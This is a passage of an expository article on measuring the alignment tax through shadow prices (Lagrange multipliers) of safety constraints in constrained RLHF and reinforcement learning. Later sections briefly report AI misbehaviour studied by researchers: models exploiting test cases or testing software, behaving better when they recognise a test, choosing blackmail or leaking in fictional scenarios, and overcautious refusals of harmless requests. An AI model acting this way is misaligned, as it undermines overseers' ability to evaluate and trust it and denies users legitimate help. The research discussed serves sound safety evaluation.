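# Shadow prices of safety constraints as a measure of the alignment tax

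## What the alignment tax is and what a shadow price measures

The alignment tax is the capability, compute, money or time a developer gives up to make an AI system meet a safety requirement. Some papers call it the safety tax. It includes the loss of usefulness when a chatbot that refuses requests about weapons also turns away students with ordinary chemistry homework, and the delay when a company releases its model three months later because of safety training.

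A shadow price, an idea from economics, is the value of one more unit of a scarce thing that has no market price. For a factory with a fixed allotment of steel, it is the extra profit that one more tonne would allow. Gao (2019), in *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem*, dates the idea to Tinbergen's work in the 1930s and credits Kantorovich with showing that it equals a Lagrange multiplier, a number obtained by solving a constrained optimisation problem.

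Suppose a developer trains an AI model to be as capable as possible while keeping its rate of harmful responses under a limit. Permitted harm is then the scarce resource, and its shadow price is the multiplier on the limit. Under conditions that do not always hold, this multiplier gives the capability lost per further unit of strictness. It is an attractive measure of the alignment tax because constrained training already produces it. But it measures only the capability lost to the last unit of strictness, whereas the tax is the total capability lost by imposing the limit.

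### Where the term comes from

The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and says the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term. The reference entry *alignment tax* lists a February 2017 page by Yudkowsky titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

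Christiano's version was broader. In a talk with slides published in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano split the job of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's impacts. The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment that the tax applied only to alignment, and described it as "extra technical cost for safety". In Christiano's view, companies and governments could become willing to accept the tax, or research could reduce it. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system, whereas if aligning a system removed all of its performance, the choice would be between an unaligned system and no system.

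In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) measured the alignment tax of simple methods, such as prompting, for making a language model helpful, honest and harmless. They found little tax on large models but warned that stronger interventions might impose a larger one.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researcher time, compute and labelers' pay that alignment requires. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of OpenAI's GPT-3, Leike roughly guessed that this tax was 5–20% of GPT-3's own development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before release. OpenAI's alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 and about three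 months by the time Leike wrote. Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax in extra compute. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline, it uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another model.

Shadow prices are mainly relevant to the performance tax. A codebase for safety training costs the same whether the developer then allows 4% or 3% of responses to be harmful, so it adds to the total tax but not to the shadow price of the limit.

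For the performance tax, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives a formula:

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

Here Φ is the score on a suite of general tests. The formula allows the tax to be negative, as it should, since Leike notes that alignment training sometimes raises scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax more strictly, as the phenomenon that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Whether the loss is inevitable is an empirical question, so the formula is the better starting point.

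### Reward models, cost models and the KL penalty

Much of the work on safety limits for language models builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write examples of good answers, and the developer fine-tunes a pretrained model to imitate them. Labelers then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses. The developer usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeler prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score, so equal scores mean even odds. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. Each response gets a single score. In the implementation that *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, every token (a word or piece of a word) earns zero except the last,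 which earns the reward for the whole response.

If one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, nobody can tell from it how much of one is given up for the other. Dai and colleagues separated the two in a method called Safe RLHF. As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it, a second set of comparisons records which of two responses is less safe, and the developer fits a cost model to those judgements, again in Bradley–Terry form, that assigns a higher cost to the more harmful response. Ideally every possible response would stay under a cost threshold, but that is hard to enforce on a neural network, so Safe RLHF limits the expected cost, an average over prompts and responses. A model can meet this limit and still produce some very harmful responses if enough of the others are safe.

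The reward model only estimates what people want, and a language model heavily optimised against it tends to produce responses that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over the possible responses. A large β keeps the trained model close to the original, and a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. Because the penalty is part of the objective, a shadow price from this training is in units of reward net of the KL penalty, and converting it into points on a test takes further work.

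### The best model within a safety budget

Write f(x) for the capability of a model x and h(x) for its measured harm. The developer's problem is to

maximise f(x) subject to h(x) ≤ d,

where d is the safety budget. A smaller budget is a stricter requirement. In the constrained form of RLHF that *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, f is expected helpfulness, h is expected harm, and the user picks d. Let V(d) be the best capability that any model achieves within the budget. The performance tax at d is then the best capability with no limit, minus V(d). This differs a little from the before-and-after subtraction, because it compares two best possible models, and a real training run may reach neither.

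Take an invented example. Let f be accuracy on a test, in percent, and h the percentage of harmful responses to a fixed set of risky prompts. The most accurate model of all scores 75 and responds harmfully 20% of the time. For budgets up to 20%,

V(d) = 75 − 0.05(20 − d)²

and for looser budgets V(d) stays at 75, because the most accurate model already meets them. A budget of 4% allows an accuracy of 75 − 0.05 × 256 = 62.2.

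Up to d = 20, this curve is a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither safety nor capability can improve without reducing the other. *SAHOO* (2026), which concerns AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, defines such a frontier between capability and drift away from alignment, and calls the points inside it dominated. A model with 58% accuracy and 4% harm would be dominated here because its developer could gain 4.2 points of accuracy with no increase in harm. Those 4.2 points are waste, and including them in the alignment tax would overstate it.

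A safety budget is compatible with the view that safety should not be traded off against other aims. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) distinguishes trade-offs among legitimate aims from vetoes, where safety or legality overrides helpfulness, and calls for systems that enforce the vetoes first. In the problem above, h(x) ≤ d works as a veto because no gain in accuracy allows a model to exceed d. The shadow price measures how much accuracy would improve per small increase in d, but it does not justify making exceptions to the limit.

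### From the multiplier to the price

Lagrange's method replaces the limit with a charge. The Lagrangian is

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ(d − h(x)),

where the multiplier λ, zero or positive, is the charge per unit of harm. For a given λ, the developer looks for the model with the highest L and ignores the budget. The tutorial *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* compares λ to a knob, which one turns until the winning model's harm equals the budget.

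In the example, the best model with harm of exactly h scores 75 − 0.05(20 − h)², so with a budget of 4 the developer maximises

75 − 0.05(20 − h)² + λ(4 − h).

The derivative with respect to h is zero when 0.1(20 − h) = λ, which gives h = 20 − 10λ. Setting λ = 1 leaves harm at 10%, well over budget, while λ = 2 reduces it to zero, which is lower than required. At λ = 1.6, harm is exactly at the 4% budget.

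If the model x* that this procedure finds has the highest L of all models and its harm equals d, then no model within the budget is more capable. Any model x within the budget has h(x) ≤ d, so the added term λ(d − h(x)) is zero or positive, and the model's capability f(x) is at most its L. Its L is at most the L of x*, which equals f(x*) because the added term is zero for x*. The tutorial calls this result the Lagrangian Sufficiency Theorem.

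The same reasoning shows that, for any λ, the highest L is an upper bound on V(d). In the example, a charge of 1 gives a bound of 64, a charge of 2 gives 63, and a charge of 1.6 gives 62.2, the true optimum. Choosing λ to make this bound as low as possible is the dual problem, which is why papers also call λ the dual variable. For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that the slope of the bound with respect to λ is the budget minus the expected cost. When expected cost exceeds the budget, the slope is negative, so raising λ lowers the bound. Constrained training follows this rule. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, the multiplier rises when expected cost exceeds d, which gives the cost term more weight in the model's next update.

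At the optimum, λ(d − h(x*)) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. Either the model uses the whole budget or the multiplier is zero. In the example, with a budget of 25%, the most accurate model leaves five percentage points unused, so the multiplier is zero and a looser budget would not improve accuracy.

The link between multiplier and price now takes only a short calculation. Because the added term vanishes at the optimum,

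V(d) = f(x*) + λ*(d − h(x*)).

Raise d by a small amount. The best model x* shifts, but this has no first-order effect, since x* already sits at the top of L, where the slope is zero. The multiplier λ* shifts too, but it multiplies d − h(x*), which is zero. Only the direct effect of d remains, and its size is λ*. So

V′(d) = λ*,

a case of what economists call the envelope theorem. Differentiating the example's formula gives V′(d) = 0.1(20 − d), which at d = 4 is 1.6, the setting at which the knob came to rest. One more percentage point of permitted harm is worth about 1.6 points of accuracy.

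### When the multiplier equals the price

All of this assumes that some setting of the knob works. In the maximisation form used here, the tutorial's test for this is whether a straight line can touch the curve V at d without passing below it anywhere. If V is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the budget grows, such a line exists at every budget inside its range. V is concave whenever f is concave, h is convex and the set of available models is convex.

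Whether the multiplier method works can depend on how the constraint is written. The tutorial's example asks, in effect, for the largest x such that √x = 2. The answer is 4, but no multiplier yields it, because for every λ the Lagrangian grows without limit as x does. If the same constraint is written as x² = 16, a multiplier of 1/8 works. A harm measure can be rewritten in the same way, so a change of scale can determine whether the method works for it.

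Language models meet the conditions as long as the developer is choosing a policy (a probability distribution over responses) and not the weights of a network. Given two policies, the developer can pick one at random to answer each prompt, and the expected reward and expected harm are then weighted averages of the two policies' values. Adjusting the odds gives every outcome on the straight line between the two policies, so V cannot fall below that line and is therefore concave. V remains concave with a KL penalty, because the penalty on a mixture is never more than the weighted average of the two penalties. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* relies on this concavity and adds Slater's condition, that at least one available policy has an expected harm strictly below the budget.

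Real training adjusts weights, and the multiplier it finds may then be the slope of a curve near V, the curve of true constrained optima, rather than of V itself. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves that the optimal multiplier is a subgradient (the slope of a supporting line) of the curve of dual optima, which are the values found through multipliers. That curve matches V only where there is no duality gap, meaning no difference between the dual optimum and the true one. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024), under the paper's assumptions, the multiplier is a subgradient of V, but at a constraint level that can differ from the one the developer set.

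Slater's condition fails at a budget of zero, the one many people would ask for first. The rate of harmful responses can't be negative, so no model in the example has a rate strictly below d = 0. At that budget, any multiplier of 2 or more keeps the rate at zero. A training run could therefore settle on a multiplier of 2 or 50, but in either case loosening the budget would at first gain only about 2 points of accuracy per percentage point of harmful responses allowed.

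Corners in the curve cause a similar problem. Gao minimises a cost that rises with x, by 1 per unit below zero and by 2 per unit above it, subject to x being at least zero. The solution is x = 0, and every number from 1 to 2 is a valid multiplier. Loosening the constraint lowers the cost by 1 per unit, while tightening it raises the cost by 2. Gao proves that each valid multiplier is an upper bound on the rate of gain from loosening, and recommends the smallest. At a corner, a developer therefore needs to know whether a quoted price applies to loosening the constraint or tightening it.

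### Marginal price and total tax

Even a correct price can mislead someone who reads it as the tax. In the example the two diverge as follows.

| Budget d (% harmful) | Best accuracy V(d) | Shadow price (points per percentage point) | Whole tax (points) | Average price (points per percentage point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 12 | 71.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 67.8 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
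| 4 | 62.2 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 55.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |

At a budget of 4%, the developer has removed 16 percentage points of harm and lost 12.8 points of accuracy. Multiplying the shadow price at that budget by the harm removed gives 1.6 × 16 = 25.6, double the true loss, because it applies the price of the last point to all 16, and removing the first points barely reduced accuracy. The tax is the sum of the prices along the way, which is the area under the price curve between d = 4 and d = 20. That area is a triangle with base 16 and height 1.6, or 12.8.

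We can therefore infer little about the tax from a shadow price unless we know how accuracy changes with the harm budget. Suppose that in another system, tightening the budget to 5% doesn't reduce accuracy, but each further percentage point reduces it by 1.6 points. At d = 4, the shadow price is 1.6, as in the running example, but the whole tax is also 1.6 points, an eighth of the tax in that example.

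Ratios of totals err in the other direction. *SAHOO* divides the capability gained since the start by the alignment drift accumulated over the same period and calls the result the Capability Alignment Ratio. This ratio is an average price, which in the example at d = 4 is 12.8/16 = 0.8, half the shadow price. The average is the right number for judging a requirement already in place, but a developer needs the slope to decide whether to make it slightly stricter.

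### What a single price can bound

Small changes are the natural use of a slope, but where V is concave the price also says something about large ones. For any other budget d′,

V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

The inequality is a standard result from Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook on convex optimisation; *On the Algorithmic Power of Spiking Neural Networks* (2018) restates it for minimisation, where the signs flip. If the multiplier stays at λ* while the budget changes from d to d′, the maximum of L changes from V(d) to V(d) + λ*(d′ − d). The inequality follows because the maximum of L is always an upper bound on the best capability at the new budget. This argument needs the Lagrangian method to work only at d, so it holds even if the curve is irregular elsewhere.

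The inequality implies that the shadow price times the change in budget is a lower bound on the accuracy lost when the budget is tightened, and an upper bound on the accuracy gained when it is loosened. In the example, tightening the budget from 4% to zero loses at least 1.6 × 4 = 6.4 points of accuracy, and the true loss is 62.2 − 55 = 7.2. Loosening it from 4% to 8% gains at most 6.4 points, and the true gain is 5.6. The misleading figure of 25.6 is still a valid upper bound on the accuracy the developer could regain by removing the limit.

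The two bounds are not equally useful. One price gives an upper bound on the accuracy gained by relaxing a safety requirement, but only a lower bound on the accuracy lost by tightening it, and the loss may be much larger if the curve steepens. An upper bound on the loss requires a second price, from a model trained at the stricter budget. In the example, the price at 2% harm is 1.8, so tightening from 4% to 2% lowers accuracy by between 3.2 and 3.6 points; the formula gives 3.4.

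## Choosing the safety requirement, the capability measure and the units

In the running example, the shadow price of 1.6 points of accuracy per percentage point of harm depends on averaging the harm rate over prompts, using a single accuracy test and setting the harm budget at 4%. A developer who instead limited the harm in the worst responses, or scored helpfulness with a reward model, would get a different number for the same system.

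### How an average limit misses severe harm

Most constrained training of language models limits expected harm. An invented example shows what this can miss. A developer tests a model on 1,000 risky prompts. Ten of them ask for help with something severe, such as making a pathogen, and the model helps with all ten. It also gives mildly harmful answers to 200 of the other 990. If a severe answer counts as 20 units of harm and a mild one as 1, total harm is 400, or an average of 0.4 per prompt. Eliminating a mild answer lowers accuracy on a general test by 0.01 points, while eliminating a severe one lowers it by 0.5 points because the model has to lose some of its knowledge of biology.

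Now the developer limits average harm to 0.25, or 250 units in total. Eliminating mild answers lowers accuracy by 0.01 points per unit of harm, and eliminating severe ones lowers it by 0.025. The best model within the limit therefore drops 150 mild answers, loses 1.5 points of accuracy and still helps with all ten pathogens. The shadow price is 0.01 points per unit of total harm. Multiplying it by the 20 units in a severe answer would suggest that stopping one lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, but the true figure is 0.5. The shadow price is correct for average harm, but the developer presumably cared more about the pathogens, and stopping help with all ten would lower accuracy by 5 points. The outcome also depends on the severity scale. If a severe answer counted as 100 units, eliminating it would lower accuracy by only 0.005 points per unit, and training would eliminate the severe answers first.

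Testing each prompt only once can hide rare harms too. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of them, so a developer would place both at the same budget. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% and Qwen to 63.9%. A widely used model receives many similar requests, even though few users ask the same question 10,000 times. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm means one harmful output a day on average.

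### Adding a margin for uncertainty

A measured harm rate is an estimate, so a developer may want to be confident that the true rate is within the budget. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, limit the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple shrinks as the number of samples grows. After training, they compute an upper confidence bound on held-out prompts and return no model if the bound exceeds the limit. In one trial at each of five cost limits, their method always produced a safe model, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest limits. The guarantee covers the cost model's scores on prompts like those in training, so it offers no protection if the cost model is wrong or users change what they ask.

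The margin itself lowers accuracy. In the running example, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 4%, and who has 1,000 test prompts, needs a model with a measured rate of about 3.1%. That model is about 1.5 points less accurate than one at exactly 4%. With 10,000 test prompts, a measured rate of 3.7% is enough, and the loss is 0.5 points. About one point of the apparent alignment tax therefore comes from using the smaller test set.

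The margin also changes the multiplier. At 3.1% actual harm, accuracy rises by 1.69 points per percentage point of actual harm. But the margin widens as harm increases, so raising the limit by one percentage point allows only about 0.88 percentage points more actual harm. The multiplier on the padded limit is therefore about 1.5, compared with 1.69 for actual harm.

### Limits on the worst tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst responses, for example the worst 1%. In the pathogen case the worst 1% are the ten severe answers, so CVaR is 20 and stays at 20 when the developer eliminates mild answers. To meet a CVaR limit of 10.5, the developer must eliminate half of the severe answers. Eliminating each one lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. It also lowers CVaR by 1.9 units, because a mild answer takes its place among the worst ten. The shadow price is therefore about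 0.26 points of accuracy per unit of CVaR.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, limit the whole distribution of costs. They rank a model's costs from lowest to highest, compare them rank by rank with those of a reference model, and require the weighted sum of the improvements to reach a set amount. Equal weights emphasise the average, while putting all the weight on the highest costs gives a CVaR-style limit. The sum counts only the ranks that improve, so meeting the requirement guarantees a better distribution only if no rank gets worse.

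They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several weightings and compared each with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The cost model classified 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a better tail but a worse average cost, with both differences well outside the spread across three training runs, and it won fewer helpfulness comparisons. Because the tail and the average favor different models, there is no single answer to which had the lower price of safety.

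Shadow prices are harder to estimate for limits on the tail. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that naive sampling discards every response outside the tail, so a limit on the worst 1% uses only one response in a hundred. The developer must also choose the CVaR level, which sets how much of the tail to count. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes it easier to compare levels, with one model that takes the level as an input and closely matches models trained separately for each level. How a developer should choose the level remains an open question.

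### Limits on every input

A stricter requirement is that every prompt meet the limit. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model this way. The probability of a refusal had to be above one threshold for every unsafe prompt and below another for every safe prompt. Without the second threshold, a model could meet the first by refusing everything. Within these limits, training kept the model as close as possible, in KL divergence, to a helpful but unsafe reference model.

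The model refused all of the held-out unsafe prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with average limits or earlier methods lowered the win rate by 9%. The perfect score did not fully carry over to a different set of prompts, where a learned classifier judged 96% of the responses harmless. In a related task, ranking passages for a search system, tightening the average limit did not remove the largest violations.

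In the safety task, the model with an average limit drifted twice as far from the reference as the model with a limit on every prompt. This is surprising, because a model that meets a limit on every prompt also meets it on average, so at the same limit the best average-limited model should do at least as well on the objective. Hounie and colleagues explain that a single multiplier over-penalises some prompts. That makes sense if the developer has to tighten the average limit until even the hardest prompts comply. If the two limits were equal, however, it would mean that training failed to find the best average-limited model, and the extra loss would come from the training method.

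A limit on every input also changes what the multiplier is. An average limit has one multiplier, while the method of Hounie and colleagues has one for each training prompt. It is tempting to treat the prompts with the largest multipliers as the ones where safety costs most. *Everywhere Learning* shows why this can be wrong. There the multiplier on a prompt is

λ(z) = P(z) / D(z),

where D(z) is how often the prompt occurs and P(z) is how sensitive the best achievable objective is to the limit on that prompt. A large multiplier may therefore only mean that the prompt is rare. If one type of prompt makes up 0.1% of the data and has a multiplier of 50, loosening its limit by one unit improves the objective at a rate of 0.05. For a type that makes up 20% of the data and has a multiplier of 1, the rate is 0.2. To price a change for a group of prompts, a developer should weight each multiplier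 by the prompt's frequency and add them up. The price of loosening every limit equally is the average multiplier.

If a prompt cannot be brought within the limit, its multiplier can grow very large. *Everywhere Learning* caps the multipliers, which is equivalent to letting any prompt exceed its limit at a fixed penalty per unit. A multiplier at the cap is the penalty the developer chose, so it does not measure the alignment tax on that prompt.

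### What the units do to the price

In the running example, the developer could count harmful responses per thousand instead of per hundred. The budget would change from 4% to 40 per thousand, and the shadow price would fall from 1.6 to 0.16 points of accuracy per unit, even though the system is the same. Multiplying the harm score and its budget by 10 divides the shadow price by 10, and multiplying the reward by 3 triples it. If training uses a KL penalty, its coefficient β has to triple along with the reward. Otherwise the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward, and training produces a different model, whose shadow price can't be calculated from the old one by a simple conversion.

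The same scaling appears in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty weight. By its theorem, the model exceeds the budget by at most ε if the weight is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. With rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the minimum weight is 100. If harm is measured in units a tenth the size, the same tolerance becomes 1 and the minimum weight falls to 10. A weight chosen this way depends on the tolerance and the reward range, so it should not be quoted as a shadow price.

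Learned scorers have less obvious units. In a Bradley–Terry model, a difference of one unit means that labelers prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. This sets the size of a unit but doesn't determine where zero falls, because adding 5 to every score changes none of the predicted preferences. A budget of zero on such a cost model may therefore not separate harmful responses from harmless ones. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push harmful responses' costs up and harmless ones' down, while the high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues omits those terms. Multipliers from the two methods could differ even if both scorers learned from the same comparisons.

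The capability measure matters as much. *Every Sample Counts* uses KL divergence from the reference model as its objective, so its multipliers measure how far the model drifts, which is only loosely related to how much helpfulness it loses.

To compare prices from different scorers, a developer can convert both to outcomes that people can interpret:

converted price = λ × (test points per unit of reward) ÷ (percentage points of harm per unit of cost).

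Suppose λ is 0.5 and, near the budget, one unit of reward corresponds to 6 points of win rate and one unit of cost to 4 percentage points of responses that people judge harmful. The shadow price is then 0.5 × 6 ÷ 4 = 0.75 points of win rate per percentage point of harmful responses. If the scorer's costs were ten times as large, λ would be 0.05 and one unit of cost would correspond to 0.4 percentage points, so the converted price would still be 0.75. The conversion rates come from models near the budget and may not hold far from it.

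If two cost models rank responses in different orders, they measure different things, and converting units won't make limits on their scores comparable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compares its own cost model with Safe RLHF's on two safe answers. One tells a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. The other refuses to help someone obtain government data and calls the attempt dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's model scores them 0.80 and 0.70, while the new model scores them 0.05 and 0.35, which reverses their order.

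### The baseline

The total tax also depends on which model the developer compares the safe model with. In the running example, the 12.8-point tax is the gap between the best model within a 4% budget, which scores 62.2, and the most capable model trained without a limit. Against a previously released model that met an 8% budget and scored 67.8, the tax is 5.6 points. A pretrained model without instruction training might score 60, which would make the tax −2.2, because the comparison counts the benefits of instruction training as benefits of safety training.

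A helpful-only model, trained with the same data and compute but no safety limit, is the right baseline for measuring the whole tax, but it requires training a model that the company probably won't release. The previous release is a reasonable baseline for deciding whether to tighten the limit again. However, it has already lost some capability to earlier safety work, so comparing against it measures only the additional tax.

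The shadow price at 4% is 1.6 with any of these baselines because it compares models on either side of the budget. This is one of its advantages over a before-and-after test, but it disappears when the baseline is part of the training problem. A KL penalty, for example, ties the trained model to its starting point, so a different starting model can change the whole trade-off curve. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* requires an improvement of 10 units over a reference model whose average cost was about zero. The same improvement over a safer reference would be a stricter requirement, probably with a higher shadow price.

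### When training exploits the scorer

All of these prices are meaningful only if the scores track real harm and capability. Training against a cost model makes this less likely, just as training against a reward model does. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, trace the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation from economic policy that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They survey 373 studies and connect over-optimised reward models with more recent cases, including a report by the evaluation organisation METR that frontier models exploited visible test cases or the testing software instead of doing the task. They caution that such examples come from particular set-ups and don't show how common the behaviour is.

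A flawed cost model can make safety seem to require less loss of helpfulness than it does. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords such as "dangerous" more than to meaning. If so, a language model can lower the cost assigned to its responses by avoiding those words, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The multiplier would then be small even though the responses were just as harmful. The paper also identifies a cause in the training data. Five responses yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, and the gap widens with more responses. Every comparison between two safe responses raises the cost assigned to the slightly less safe one.

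The usual remedy is to judge the trained model with a scorer that played no part in training. Chittepu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge responses to prompts from HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests that none of their models had trained on. Their CVaR version produced the less harmful response in 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF and the more harmful one in 25%, with the rest tied. Given a spread of seven or eight points between runs, this four-point difference is weak evidence of an advantage, and much less impressive than the tail results from the cost model.

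Human judgements provide a further check. The classifier in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* agrees with people about 92% of the time, but the remaining 8% is twice a harm budget of 4%. If the classifier is wrong equally often about safe and harmful responses, a true harm rate of 4% appears as 11.4%, and a perfectly safe model appears to have a rate of 8%. The price is distorted less, because a change of one percentage point in true harm appears as 0.84 points. The running example's price would be 1.9 instead of 1.6. Errors that favour particular kinds of response, as keywords do, are more damaging because training can exploit them. For tail limits, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* suggests having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, but leaves this to future work.

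### Safety scores that track capability

Some safety benchmarks mislead even when no model is trained to score well on them, because they partly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) showed that apparent safety progress can be hard to separate from gains in capability. If the most capable model also has the best safety score, it already meets the budget, so the multiplier is zero. A before-and-after test may even find a negative tax, though the multiplier can't fall below zero. A zero shadow price could therefore mean that the safety requirement doesn't reduce capability, or only that the benchmark measured something other than safety.

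*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed this up by running four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. Across 20 models, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Answering "unsafe" every time would earn an F1 of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. A developer who used F1 as the safety measure could therefore find that safety and capability rise together, or reward a model for calling every record unsafe.

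More capable models can also look less safe. Wang and colleagues found that models with better scores on knowledge tests more often chose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a simpler reason why a more capable model may look worse: GPT-5 may be able to help with weapon design, while GPT-2 can't. If harm is measured this way, part of the shadow price of safety comes from making the model less capable.

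Neither pattern shows that safety and capability are the same thing. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that the two are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability by more than general improvement would predict. Correlations across models are also weak evidence about the trade-off within one model, and they can be badly misleading when the sample is small. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 across seven models between safety on one benchmark and correct recognition of safe records on another, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02.

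Before using a harm measure to calculate a shadow price, a developer can check how strongly it correlates with tests of general capability and what score a model gets by always refusing or always answering "unsafe". It also helps to report separately how often the model stops harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses safe ones.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *EvalSafetyGap* describes experiments that compare how a model behaves when it has and has not been led to think someone is monitoring it. Ulurmak and Kurban advise that any claim about test recognition state the conditions, scoring procedure and number of cases, since results vary with the set-up.

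In the running example, if the model is half as harmful in tests as in use, the total tax looks too small and the shadow price too large. A measured harm rate of 4% then corresponds to 8% in use, where accuracy is 67.8. The developer would report a tax of 7.2 points, but limiting harm in use to 4% would lower accuracy by 12.8 points. Each measured percentage point also stands for two real ones, so the measured shadow price would be 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, higher than the true shadow price of 1.6 at 4%. A second judge can't correct this error if it scores the same test responses. The developer needs to measure harm in conditions that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

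## Reading the price from constrained reinforcement learning

Language-model developers borrowed most of their methods for training under a safety limit from robotics and control. In a simulated robot task, the simulator counts collisions directly, so the problems with learned scorers and models recognizing tests don't arise, and researchers can repeat a training run hundreds of times. If a multiplier is hard to interpret as a price in these tasks, it will be even harder to interpret as one in a language model.

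### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes a system that acts in steps. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The usual aim is to maximise the return, or total reward, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1.

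A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost to each step, such as 1 for touching a hazard, and a limit d on the expected total cost. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R and J_C are the expected total reward and cost of policy π. The cost limit is the safety budget under another name.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) cites Eitan Altman's 1999 work for two basic results. If at least one policy meets the limit, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. If the problem is finite and all the transition probabilities are known, linear programming finds an optimal policy. Solving the linear program also gives the shadow price of the limit. This method can't handle a robot with continuous sensor readings and unknown dynamics, so researchers train a neural network by trial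 and error and adjust the multiplier during training.

### Dual ascent

The standard procedure is called dual ascent.

1. Choose a starting multiplier λ, often 0 or 1.
2. Train the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, using reward minus λ times cost as the reward at each step.
3. Run the policy and measure its average total cost, J_C.
4. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size, and go back to training.

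The second step works because the expected total of reward minus λ times cost is J_R − λJ_C, which is the Lagrangian without its constant term λd. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore do the training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

In the running example, the best model for a multiplier of λ has a harm rate of 20 − 10λ percent. With a budget of 4% and η = 0.05, the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, halving its distance from the true shadow price of 1.6 each time. The harm rate falls from 20% to 12%, 8%, 6% and 5%. A developer who stopped at 1.4 would have the shadow price for a 6% budget instead of a 4% budget.

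### Why the multiplier oscillates

This calculation assumes that the developer finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier λ before changing it. That takes a lot of computation, so most implementations improve the policy a little, adjust λ, and repeat, which means the policy is not yet the best one for the current λ.

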